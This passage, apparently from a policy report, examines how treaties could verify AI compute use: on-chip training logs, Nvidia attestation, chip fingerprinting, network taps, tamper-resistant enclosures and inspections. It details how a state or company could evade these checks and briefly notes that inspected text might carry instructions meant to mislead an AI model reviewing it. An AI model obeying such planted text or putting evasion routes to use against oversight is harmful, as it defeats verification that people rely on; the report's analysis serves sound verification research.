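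Monfared and colleagues' own experiments avoid relying on the firmware. A remote computer sends the chip a problem and times the answer. One test makes the chip hash data that should be in its own memory, and a slow answer suggests it had to fetch the data from elsewhere. Other tests measure how much computing power is free. These measurements may show that a chip is busier than its owner admits, but they don't identify the model it is working on. The researchers present them as indicators of use, not proof.

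Other researchers have kept Shavit's general method but moved the recorder off the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all data entering and leaving a data centre. The prover would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a design closer to Shavit's, in which a separate secure processor, in a tamper-proof box beside the AI chip, takes the memory snapshots. It estimates that one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips.

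Baker and colleagues think recording activity on the chip offers the most insight into what chips have done and could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They also see severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers, and say that insecure chips may need replacing. The general idea still attracts interest. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found some form of proof of training in four and the re-running of declared work in three, but they too describe the solutions as unfinished.

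### Reinforcement learning and inference

Shavit designed the scheme mainly for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, existing dataset. A developer can then improve the model through reinforcement learning. In online reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores given to its own answers, which means much of the training data is created during the run.

When a model trains on data it generates itself, the prover cannot commit to that data at the start. As Shavit recognised, this removes the best defence against forgery. The prover could commit to each batch as it appears, but by then it knows the current weights and can more easily choose data that steer training towards the result it wants. The verifier would also need to check that the recorded answers really came from the model at that stage, which means reproducing inference as well as training,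 and inference is not perfectly repeatable either.

Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning after the first stage, also begins from weights that are not random, so the rule about random starting weights does not help. The verifier would have to trace the model back to an earlier run whose transcript it had already accepted. Models that existed before the agreement may have no such transcript. One remedy would be to register hashes of all existing models on the first day and accept those models as starting points, but the verifier would have to make sure that the prover had not left any out.

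The runs may also be much smaller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits post-training, even of models trained before the agreement, to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a tenth of its limit for a full training run. On H100s at full speed, a run of that size would take about 1,160 chip-days and leave about 116 snapshots at Shavit's rate. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would leave a hundred times as many. Taking snapshots more often would make up some of the difference, but would also interrupt legitimate work more often.

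Inference is easier to check in one respect because the weights stay fixed, so the verifier can compare a snapshot with the corresponding part of a declared model without retraining anything. Shavit considered this one of the more straightforward cases. But the snapshot would have to include any small sets of weights added to the main model. Gargiulo and Kulp's most successful disguise was to train only such an addition during ordinary inference, and a snapshot that left it out would still match the declared model.

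A match also shows only which model was on the chip, not what users asked, what the model answered or how much work it did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says future agreements may need to focus on inference or post-training instead of pretraining. If an agreement limited how states use a model they are allowed to have, a state could use a chip to break those limits all month, and the snapshot would still show a permitted model.

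## Remote reports and physical possession

According to the second premise, a distant verifier can't rely on a chip's reports about itself, because the prover has the chip and may have altered it. Whether that is right depends on exactly what the chip signs and how hard it is for the owner to extract the chip's secrets.

### How a chip reports on itself

Remote attestation is a procedure in which hardware sends a distant party a signed report of the firmware and software it is running. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how Nvidia's H100 does this, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and its driver, the program through which the host processor controls it. The procedure has seven steps:

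1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key. Only a security processor inside the chip can read the secret key.
2. When the chip starts, it runs a piece of firmware only if Nvidia has signed it. It also hashes the firmware, and the resulting hash is called a measurement.
3. The chip combines its secret key with some of the measurements to make a second pair of keys, which it uses to sign reports. Different firmware would produce different keys.
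4. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip returns a signed report containing the nonce and 64 records, each with the hash of one component.
6. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the key that signed the report back to Nvidia's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy. It also asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
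7. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of the firmware and driver. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

The nonce prevents a simple fraud. Without it, the prover could save one good report and send it again every day.

The secret key and the fixed circuits that use it are the chip's root of trust. Each later stage of the start-up is checked by an earlier one, but no earlier stage exists to check the root. Outsiders can't check it easily either. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University could not establish which of two processors on the chip produces the report, because the one named in a 2023 conference talk differs from the one named in Nvidia's patents. They thought this made no difference to security, but a foreign government would still be relying on a design it cannot examine.

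### A tool from cloud computing

Nvidia built attestation for its customers, not for treaty inspectors. It is part of confidential computing, which keeps a data centre's operator from reading the data of companies that rent its machines. The customer's program runs in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, and the host processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the operator never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that an encrypted connection extends this protection to the AI chip, and that the customer can request attestation from both the host processor and the AI chip before trusting the machine.

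A regulator could ask for the same reports. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) develops this idea. TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are the protected areas in which such programs run. An AI company would agree to use only software that logs its work and enforces the agreed limits. The regulator would review that software once, then use attestation to confirm that each machine had loaded it, without reading any user's conversations.

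The number of chips one protected environment can cover depends on the hardware generation. The figures for the two older generations come from *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), and those for the newest come from Nvidia's current product page. The last column refers to Fleet Intelligence, a free service that lets owners monitor their Nvidia chips.

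| Generation | Chips in one protected environment | Links between those chips | Attestation through Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 1, or 8 in one server | Unencrypted | No |
| Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | 72 in one rack | Protected | Yes |

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the technology as better suited to checking single chips than to attesting a full frontier training run. The Vera Rubin rack only partly closes that gap. A run on 2,048 chips, the number Arcee used for Trinity Large, would need 29 such racks, and the verifier would have to combine their reports and find out separately what passed between the racks.

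Lost performance is no longer much of an obstacle, since Nvidia says a protected system can reach up to 98% of the performance of an unprotected one. Confidentiality poses a more awkward problem because it removes some of the evidence a verifier might want. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the full confidential mode turns off the chip's performance counters, which record in detail how heavily its parts are used, because they could reveal what a customer is computing. A version used to verify a treaty might have to turn some of them back on.

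### Asking again every day

An attestation describes a chip at one moment. If the verifier repeats the challenge on a schedule, each reply is a liveness ping, a sign that the holder of the key is still running and reachable. The chip's response time can also put an upper limit on its distance from the verifier. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already does something similar for commercial customers, running integrity checks daily or on demand through a small program that the owner installs on each machine.

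A missed ping shows that something has changed, but the verifier can't tell whether the owner sold the chip, moved it to a secret site or unplugged it for repair. Pings also reveal little about what the chip does between them. Answering them takes very little time, so the owner can use the chip for almost any work during the rest of the day.

Nvidia's role could deter some states. Even a verifier that does its own comparison, as Gu and colleagues describe, gets the reference values and the list of revoked certificates from Nvidia. If it uses Nvidia's attestation service, the company also collects IP addresses and each chip's unique identity. A state with military chips may not want an American company to have that information.

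### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that something holding the chip's secret key signed this measurement after the verifier sent this nonce. To conclude that a particular chip is running approved firmware, the verifier has to assume that the key is still only in that chip and that nobody has altered the hardware that took the measurement. The signature can't confirm either assumption, because a copied key works on any computer and a genuine chip with altered circuits could sign a false measurement.

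Monfared and colleagues concluded that traditional remote attestation fails when the verifier trusts neither the host machine nor the AI chip, so they tried timing puzzles instead.

The verifier must also trust the manufacturer. Gloria Z finds this the hardest part of the scheme to accept, because anyone who can certify a key can make reports for a chip that does not exist. Requiring signatures from several parties would spread the trust but not remove the need for it.

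Even if all these assumptions hold, the report covers less than most agreements would need. The H100's own report identifies its firmware and driver, but a chip with genuine firmware can still train a forbidden model. Attesting the virtual machine as well would cover the software loaded at launch, but would leave two gaps.

One problem with remote reports is that software can behave differently depending on settings the measurement omits, or change after it starts. Gloria Z cites the security company Trail of Bits, whose audit of WhatsApp's private AI system heavily emphasized incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities. Careful engineering can probably fix most of these.

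The other gap is harder to close. A perfect report from one virtual machine says nothing about the next one. The operator can start a second virtual machine with different software, and neither can see what the other is doing. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, that keeps 1% of its capacity out of its declarations. The hidden part would perform

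10,000 × 0.01 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second

and would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the draft superintelligence treaty's limit for a full training run, in about 116 days. To prevent this, every chip would have to account for all its time, which current attestation does not require. The operator in this example doesn't need to break any of the chip's protections, so an inspector looking for tampering would find nothing wrong.

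### An owner with unlimited time

Confidential computing assumes that an attacker has limited opportunities. The typical threat is another customer on the same machine, or a data centre employee who abuses administrator access. Locked cages and cameras deter most employees from interfering with the hardware. Under a treaty, the prover owns the cages and cameras, and it can work on a chip for years in its own laboratory. If it ruins one, it can start again with another.

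Manufacturers acknowledge this limit. In Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper, Nvidia promises that its protections withstand software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as eavesdropping on the connections between components. The paper lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope for both Blackwell and Hopper. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) reports that researchers with physical access have already broken similar protections on recent processors.

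The limit is partly a commercial choice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can help each other, describes a trend towards protections that hardly slow the computer down, even if they are less resistant to physical attack. That is reasonable for a cloud company whose customers already trust the physical security of its buildings. A treaty might justify slower and more expensive protection, but few commercial customers would pay for it.

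Possession may also be less of an advantage than it seems. Each chip has its own key, so copying one key lets the prover impersonate only one chip. Gu and colleagues add that sophisticated physical attacks are technically difficult and likely to damage the silicon permanently. A state that wanted to complete a forbidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days would need about 1,300 H100s at full speed. If every one of them had to send false reports, the state would have to defeat the protections on each chip. It would probably lose some chips and have to explain why they had stopped responding.

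This makes large violations harder than small ones, which helps the verifier, but it holds only if the attack stays difficult. A state laboratory might get better with practice, and an attacker could exploit a firmware flaw on every chip of the same model without damaging any of them. AI chips also fail often enough that a few dozen dead ones may not look suspicious.

### Chips that resist their owners

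A better chip could make the second premise false. A FlexHEG is a secure processor that enforces agreed rules on an AI chip and resists tampering. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, with a strong enough version the verifier would not need to know where chips are, because it could govern them remotely and trust that nobody had interfered with them.

Nobody has shown that tamper protection would hold against a state. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They considered robust protection against tampering essential, possibly up to the level of state attackers, and listed it among the open challenges. Existing chips will be in use for years in any case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements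 About AI Development* says that H100s appear to have a defence against reinstalling old firmware, but that it is probably too weak, so even this basic requirement may require new chips.

Some security researchers propose securing the building instead. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests having an outside body certify the site and adding sensors that detect physical access to the machines, an approach it attributes to Apple. *Proof of Cloud* treats the data centre as a neutral third party that would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its customers' hardware. This makes sense for a commercial cloud, but much less when the data centre belongs to the state under inspection, or to a company that the state can order to cooperate and keep quiet. Certification and sensors might still work there, but somebody would have to visit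 the site to set them up.

### Fingerprints in place of keys

Another approach identifies the chip without a stored secret, using the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between any two chips. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tests whether ordinary software can measure these differences well enough to recognise a particular chip.

Their program makes the chip's many processing units race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, and the program records that order over many rounds as a fingerprint. The verifier chooses a number, called a seed, that determines which part of each unit joins the race and how long it waits first, so the same chip gives a different fingerprint for every seed.

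Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for a large set of secret seeds. The verifier would later send one of those seeds and compare the answer with the record. It would use each seed only once, so the prover could not reuse an old answer.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the registered record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. Using a single run, they identified the chip correctly 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, accuracy rose to 100% (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%).

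These are good results for a first test, but 24 chips is a very small sample. A large data centre may have 100,000 chips, and the more chips there are, the more likely two of them are to look alike. Tee and Happel expect that telling that many apart would require more fingerprints per chip. They also don't yet know whether a fingerprint stays the same when a chip ages, is transported or runs at a different temperature.

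Registering a chip for five years of daily checks would also take the manufacturer almost 12 hours. It would need 1,825 seeds, with eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, as in the experiment. For chips already in use, somebody would have to register them on site and make sure the responses came from the right chip.

The greatest uncertainty is whether a determined prover could produce the right answer without the chip, for instance by simulating it. Tee and Happel acknowledge that ruling this out would take repeated rounds of attack and redesign. Their method is meant to show that the chip is near the server as well as genuine, so it also depends on timing. A prover that could make the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal at the speed of light to travel more than 4,000 kilometres and back.

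A fingerprint also solves only part of the problem. It could make a copied key useless, because the key would no longer identify the chip. But it doesn't show which firmware the chip is running or whether somebody has altered its other circuits, and a genuine chip under the prover's control would still have a genuine fingerprint. The method is probably best used alongside attestation, to check that each signed report comes from the chip named in it.

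### Companies and states

Attestation may already be good enough against most provers. A cloud company that wanted to forge reports from thousands of chips would need rare skills and a lot of expensive equipment, and its employees would have to keep the secret. It would also risk prosecution and the loss of its supply of new chips. Few companies would take those risks to avoid a reporting rule.

In December 2025, Nvidia described its fleet monitoring as optional. On 30 November 2026, the company made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips.

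Nvidia will supplement remote reports by sending people to make physical checks on site, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The company may have reasons other than doubt about its keys, since Fleet Intelligence offers no attestation for Hopper chips and a smuggler can leave the program off a machine. Still, the manufacturer, which knows the hardware better than anyone, evidently sees a use for visits even when the likely cheats are companies.

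Gloria Z thinks that a state could carry out some physical attacks relatively easily, and that a treaty would also have to account for collusion between governments and chipmakers. Gloria Z is still optimistic about the longer term. Companies already sell private AI services that depend on attestation, so they have a financial reason to fix its weaknesses, and projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra have published security chip designs that anyone can examine. AI may help to find and repair flaws faster, although it will also help attackers.

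For now, the second premise holds firmly for states and the chips they already have. It is weaker for companies, because a remote report backed by the threat of an occasional inspection may be enough for them.

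## Checks placed around the chip instead of inside it

A verifier that can't trust a chip's reports could instead try using equipment on the cables to record the data going in and the results coming out. Every useful computation needs both, so if the records were complete, the third premise would be false and inspectors would have little reason to examine the chips.

### On-chip and off-chip equipment

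Harack and colleagues use "off-chip" for verification hardware anywhere except on the AI chip. They see clear advantages in on-chip features, which are close to the computation and hard for a cheat with few resources to alter. A chip can also enforce a rule, for example by withholding some capabilities until it receives a licence.

But a new on-chip feature requires new chips. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimated that adding one to all the leading designs might take one to four years. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the older ones in frontier AI development. The total would be 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts serious work.

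Secrecy is the other difficulty, because rival states would want to examine how a chipmaker designs and manufactures its chips, and the chipmaker would want to protect its trade secrets. Off-chip equipment has a narrower job, so it can use older and simpler technology that engineers from both sides can build together. Harack and colleagues think deploying it might take as little as several months of focused work.

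| | On the chip | Off the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Time before use | Several years for a new feature | Perhaps several months |
| Chips already in use | Limited to the features they have | Can work with any of them |
| Inspecting the design | Exposes trade secrets | Possible for both sides |
| View of the computation | Direct | Through traffic, power or other signals |
| Main ways to cheat | Alter the chip or copy its key | Alter the equipment or bypass it |

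Off-chip equipment that uses simple chips made with older methods is easier to inspect. But Harack and colleagues note that even relatively unsophisticated attackers might succeed against such chips, so somebody also has to guard the equipment.

### Recording the traffic on a cable

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a detailed off-chip design. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, and invites specialists to point out its mistakes. It assumes the worst case, in which each side is a government working with all of its companies.

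The design divides a data centre into pods, groups of perhaps a few hundred chips that work closely together. Each pod may communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. A network tap on each cable copies the passing traffic, hashes it and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the prover keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to show the data behind them and how its chips produced that data.

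Tapping the outer cable is practical for inference because requests and answers cross it as tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Training is harder to monitor this way. The monitored area might have to include every chip in the run, or the taps would have to handle the much heavier traffic between chips, probably by recording random samples.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The prover's secrets pass through the verifier's tap, so the prover needs to know that only hashes leave it. A splitter sends the prover a copy of everything the tap transmits, and the prover recomputes the hashes from its own data and compares them. The prover's relay then passes the hashes on at randomised times, which removes any message hidden in their timing, and another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the relay did not alter the hashes. A splitter is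 little more than two glass fibres fused together, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope. Cankaya prefers this arrangement because arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Much of the technology exists. The Frankfurt stock exchange's operator, for example, used 60 devices to tap and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. However, the design makes strong assumptions about physical security:

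- Guards and sensors continuously watch the building's perimeter, the people who enter, the devices they touch and the cabling of the taps. Sensors also listen for suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers.
- Inspectors examine random samples of the splitters and sensors, and confirm who made each device.
- Neither side trusts a chip that it did not make at home, even after inspecting it.

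Random inspection is thus part of the design, although the inspectors look mainly at the monitoring equipment.

A prover could also try to send hidden signals past the tap by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers keeping such leaks below kilobits per second much more achievable than stopping them completely. At one kilobit per second, leaking a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 125 characters of text every second, enough for the answers to many forbidden questions. The draft leaves open how much secret work a channel of a given size would allow.

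Nobody has settled how to install and power the taps securely. Much of the traffic on the cable, such as logins and routine file transfers, has nothing to do with AI, yet the prover would have to explain almost all of what leaves the pod. One reader objected that the system needs at least a chip-tracking method that both sides trust, because a government could build a data centre without the verifier knowing. The author agreed but treated the problem as outside the draft's scope.

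### Checking one answer

Suppose a customer asks a permitted model to summarise a contract, and the model writes an answer of 300 tokens. The check would go as follows:

1. The request and answer cross the tapped cable among other traffic. The tap hashes the stream in fixed groups of packets, without knowing what they contain.
2. Both sides store the hashes. The prover also keeps the data and a manifest, a list of its claims about them. One entry says that hashes 5,001 to 5,040 cover this request and answer, and names the model.
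3. Weeks later, the verifier picks hash 5,017 at random. It sends the choice over a one-way link to a secure room in the prover's data centre. The room contains separate computers that the prover, the verifier and a third party trust.
4. The prover supplies the data behind hashes 5,001 to 5,040 and the settings the chips used.
5. Each party's computer hashes the data. If the hashes match, it reassembles the request and the answer.
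6. Each computer passes the request to a faster machine, which runs the declared model again. This machine never sees the original answer, so even a compromised one can't simply copy it.
7. Each computer compares the new answer with the original, then checks whether the agreement permits the model and the use.
8. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a minimal result leaves the room.

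Suppose the two answers agree for 211 tokens and differ at the 212th. The prover may have used a different model, or the difference may be an innocent effect of rounding. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. In common 64-bit arithmetic, (10<sup>16</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>16</sup> gives 0, while (10<sup>16</sup> − 10<sup>16</sup>) + 1 gives 1. On an AI chip, the order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. If the manifest gave a batch size of 32 when it was 31, an honest answer could fail the check.

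To prevent this, Cankaya would have the prover record the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference. With these records, software can imitate the original rounding on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but has not yet made the program efficient.

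The possible results differ in what they prove:

| Result | What it proves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The data are missing or do not match the hash | The prover has failed to produce what it committed to | Whether it is hiding something or has lost or damaged the data |
| The hash matches but the new answer differs | The declared settings do not reproduce the answer | Whether the cause is a false setting, a fault or a different model |
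| The parties' computers disagree | At least one of them is wrong | Which one, and whether somebody intended it |
| Everything matches | The declared work explains this traffic | What else the chips did |

A single mismatch therefore proves little about intent. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let a cheat blame faults. Cankaya calls for a procedure, agreed in advance, in which the prover reveals more and more until both sides can tell a fault from cheating. Repeated mismatches from one pod, with no fault that engineers could reproduce, would be much stronger evidence of cheating than one wrong token.

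Exact recomputation also makes it harder to smuggle information. Harack and colleagues warn that a prover could hide it in the last digits of ordinary outputs, where small differences look like noise. The prover can't do this if every digit has to match.

Even a perfect match may not reveal a forbidden use of a permitted model. An AI model could judge what the text was for, but the text might contain instructions meant to mislead the model. If the records are kept, the verifier can test them again with better software, so a cheat has to worry about future tests too.

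A match also doesn't rule out secret work whose results are still inside the pod. Cankaya suggests filling the pod's memory with random data, which would leave no room for hidden results, then requesting randomly chosen pieces of it and timing the replies. This would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives. The verifier would also need to tell from the timing whether a reply came from the right server or its neighbour, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that this can be done.

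### A second processor beside the chip

A flexHEG, the tamper-resistant rule-enforcing processor mentioned earlier, moves the monitoring much closer to the computation. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* argued that the device would remove the need for central chip registers, location checks "or even human inspections". This depended on an enclosure in which any break-in would permanently disable the chip, for example by igniting a small charge of nanothermite, which burns very hot.

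Petrie and Aarne developed the idea further. Their design has a secure enclosure and a guarantee processor, a small computer with an open design that checks the AI chip's work. In the strongest version, an "interlock" sits on the only route for data and instructions into the chip. It would work like this:

1. The operator declares which chips will communicate. Their guarantee processors exchange encryption keys, so that only approved chips can read the data.
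2. The interlock observes what enters and leaves the AI chip.
3. The guarantee processor repeats a random portion of the calculations to confirm that the chip did what the operator declared.
4. It checks the work against the agreed rules and signs a certificate that reveals only whether the work complied. It may also be able to stop work that breaks the rules.
5. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the damage remains visible or, in a stricter version, the device disables the chip.

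Such a device could count operations, which power measurements do badly. Each interlock would log how many operations each chip has contributed to the data it holds, and send this log along with the data. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. Separate entries for A and B give the correct total of 3,000, whereas a single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log for a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

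A cheat could try to reset the count by exporting a partly trained model and bringing it back as new data. One remedy is to hold all incoming data for three months unless an auditor has approved it. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run, a cheat who wanted 10<sup>27</sup> would need ten runs in a row, and the nine delays between runs would add up to more than two years.

To avoid waiting for new AI chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card that connects the chips to the rest of the data centre. Large cloud companies have built their own systems around these cards, so the change would be costly. The card would also miss some traffic, such as the data that chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks exchange over separate direct links. An interlock on the card would monitor that group mostly from outside, much as a network tap does.

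The enclosure may be harder to build than the processor. It has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from each chip, and ideally nobody should open it once it is closed, but chips break. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. A large enclosure is quicker to develop than one for a single chip but more likely to contain a broken part, so including spare chips would help.

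Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best current enclosures, though they can't say how much it would cost per device. For checking past work, they think it is enough if a break-in leaves visible damage and nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. This standard is more realistic than the 2024 memo's goal, but it again requires inspectors to look for the damage.

### Paired data centres

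Harack and colleagues separate the place where the prover works from the place where the verifier's tests run. The first is the prover's own data centre. The second is a neutral data centre, probably in a third country, which both sides inspect and help to secure. A complete check would have six steps:

1. Both sides examine the hardware in the two data centres and install continuous monitoring.
2. They control every connection to the outside, so that no data can cross the boundary unnoticed.
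3. The prover trains or runs its models. The equipment produces commitments to the data and code, which go to the verifier.
4. The prover sends the actual data, in encrypted form, to the neutral data centre.
5. Computers there test the data against the commitments and the rules and release only the results, much like Shavit's trusted cluster. The verifier can keep parts of its tests secret from the prover.
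6. The computers verifiably delete the data.

The commitments could come from confidential computing on the chips, from equipment on the network, or from both. If both were used, a cheater would have to defeat two systems with different roots of trust.

This resembles Cankaya's design, except that the secrets leave the prover's building. Cankaya would keep them there, even in encrypted form, which requires a secure room at every monitored site. Each room might need only three racks of computers, but every additional room is another place from which secrets could leak. A shared neutral data centre would be easier to guard intensively, but valuable data would have to move to another country. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory there if it feared an attack.

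When automated tests can't settle a dispute, human assessors could examine selected data in the neutral data centre and report a simple yes or no. But the assessors would remember what they saw, so in an extreme case they might have to live and work in isolation for years afterwards. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations.

The paper also acknowledges that its design does not cover AI models that use outside tools such as the internet. This is a serious gap because many AI agents search the web or operate other software. With a record of the incoming traffic, the verifier could give the model the same web page again, but could not tell from the record whether the page came from an ordinary website or one of the prover's secret computers.

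There is no publicly known way to secure the neutral data centre either. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about data-centre computation, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the secure room and the neutral data centre, and in principle Shavit's trusted cluster too. The prover would use them to show that a committed model produced a given answer. In 2025 Harack and colleagues still considered them impractical at scale. Cankaya, in a 2026 draft, treats them as a backup but argues that random sampling makes their overhead less of an obstacle.

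The best example in the draft is zkLLM. For a language model with 13 billion weights, it needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 93 such chips could produce about 10,000 proofs a day. If the verifier chose the answers at random and every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.03% of all the answers were false. The time appears to grow roughly with the square root of the model's size. If that trend continues far enough, a model 100 times larger would need about 930 chips, which a large data centre could afford.

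Besides being slow, these proofs describe a slightly different calculation from the chip's, because they work with whole numbers and AI chips use rounded fractions. Reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem. The usual methods also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers. Researchers have found a way to hide this for convolutional networks, an older type of model often used for images, but large language models would need a similar method.

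More fundamentally, a proof covers only the work the prover presents. It can show that a permitted model wrote an answer, but not that the chips did nothing else that day. The verifier would still need the taps, or some other complete record, to know which answers to ask about.

### Inspecting the monitors

A tap can be genuine and work perfectly while a second cable carries traffic around it. The tap's hashes would all match, and the record would not show the other cable. Inspectors have to search for such a cable, just as they have to confirm that every chip that should have a flexHEG enclosure has one, and that nobody has replaced the enclosure since the last visit.

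The third premise therefore holds, though in a weaker form than it first appears. Off-chip equipment could eventually replace most of the records that Shavit wanted chips to keep about themselves, but it can't replace a physical check that the equipment is in place, covers everything and is unaltered.

But it may make that check much easier. A data centre with 100,000 chips in pods of 200 would have 500 pods. If each pod had one monitored cable, inspectors could probably examine all 500 taps instead of a sample, although they would still have to look for connections that bypass the taps. However, each tap would also matter more, because a prover who needed 1,300 chips for a forbidden run would have to alter or bypass the monitoring of only seven pods.

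## What a physical inspection can establish about a chip

Inspecting a chip is worthwhile only if the fourth premise holds, which is that interference with a chip, or a violation that ran on it, leaves traces an inspector can detect. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, which allows less than two hours per chip in a working year of 220 eight-hour days.

### One inspection from start to finish

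Suppose the verifier draws an H100 at random from its chip register and sends the prover the serial number. The verifier has learned nothing yet, but the prover now knows which chip it has to prepare for inspection.

The verifier can send an inspector to the data centre, which may be cheaper if several of the selected chips are in one building. Or the prover can ship the chip to a neutral site. Shavit thinks this is practical because AI chips usually sit in servers that come out of their racks easily, and the prover can take out the storage drives first. Removing the drives would not remove the log if the chip keeps its hashes in its own permanent memory.

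A neutral site can have microscopes and other heavy equipment, and nobody from the verifier's side has to enter the prover's building. But the inspector there can't see what the chip was connected to, and the prover handles the server alone until it arrives.

The inspector first checks the serial number. Manufacturers often burn it into the chip, so the inspector can read it both on the outside and through software. A match identifies the chip and shows that the prover still has it. Reading the number both ways makes sense because a prover might fake either the printed number or the one reported by software on a substitute chip.

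A match does not show that the parts around the chip are original. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker may find a way to take apart and reassemble an AI accelerator without breaching the chip. They mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. One remedy they suggest is for the components to compare identifiers and stop working if the combination is new.

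Next, the inspector reads the log, preferably with the verifier's own computer, and compares the hashes of the recorded weights with the training transcripts that the prover has reported. A hash that matches no transcript is strong evidence of undeclared training. One empty log is only weak evidence that a chip did no training, because at Shavit's suggested rate, a chip that trains models for thirty days has a 5% chance of saving no snapshots. The chance that three such chips would all have empty logs is one in 8,000.

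No chip in use today is known to keep such a log, so this step is missing. An inspector could learn a good deal about an H100's physical condition, but almost nothing about what it computed last month.

Finally, the inspector checks whether anyone has physically altered the parts that record the log and authenticate the firmware. The log's value depends on this check, because a prover who had disabled logging could present a clean record. The inspector would look for marks on the package, replaced components and broken seals, and compare the chip with photographs from an earlier visit.

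Some attacks don't leave the visible damage that Shavit relies on. O'Gara and colleagues point out that side-channel techniques, which extract information from effects such as a chip's power use, keep improving. A prover who copied the secret key this way, or who exploited a flaw in the firmware, might be able to present an undamaged chip. The tools for more invasive attacks are also getting cheaper, including focused ion beams, which can add or remove material on a finished chip.

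Inspectors will miss some physical damage too, so they will have to examine more chips. Shavit's calculation assumes that one altered chip in the sample is enough to catch the prover. If inspectors recognised only one altered chip in four, they would need to examine roughly four times as many chips.

### How well seals work

Four terms describe how hardware can be protected. O'Gara and colleagues define them roughly as follows:

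- Tamper-proof hardware is beyond the abilities and budget of any relevant attacker.
- Tamper-resistant hardware is too expensive for some attackers to break, but not for all of them.
- Tamper-evident hardware does not stop an attack, but an inspector can notice quickly and cheaply that one has happened.
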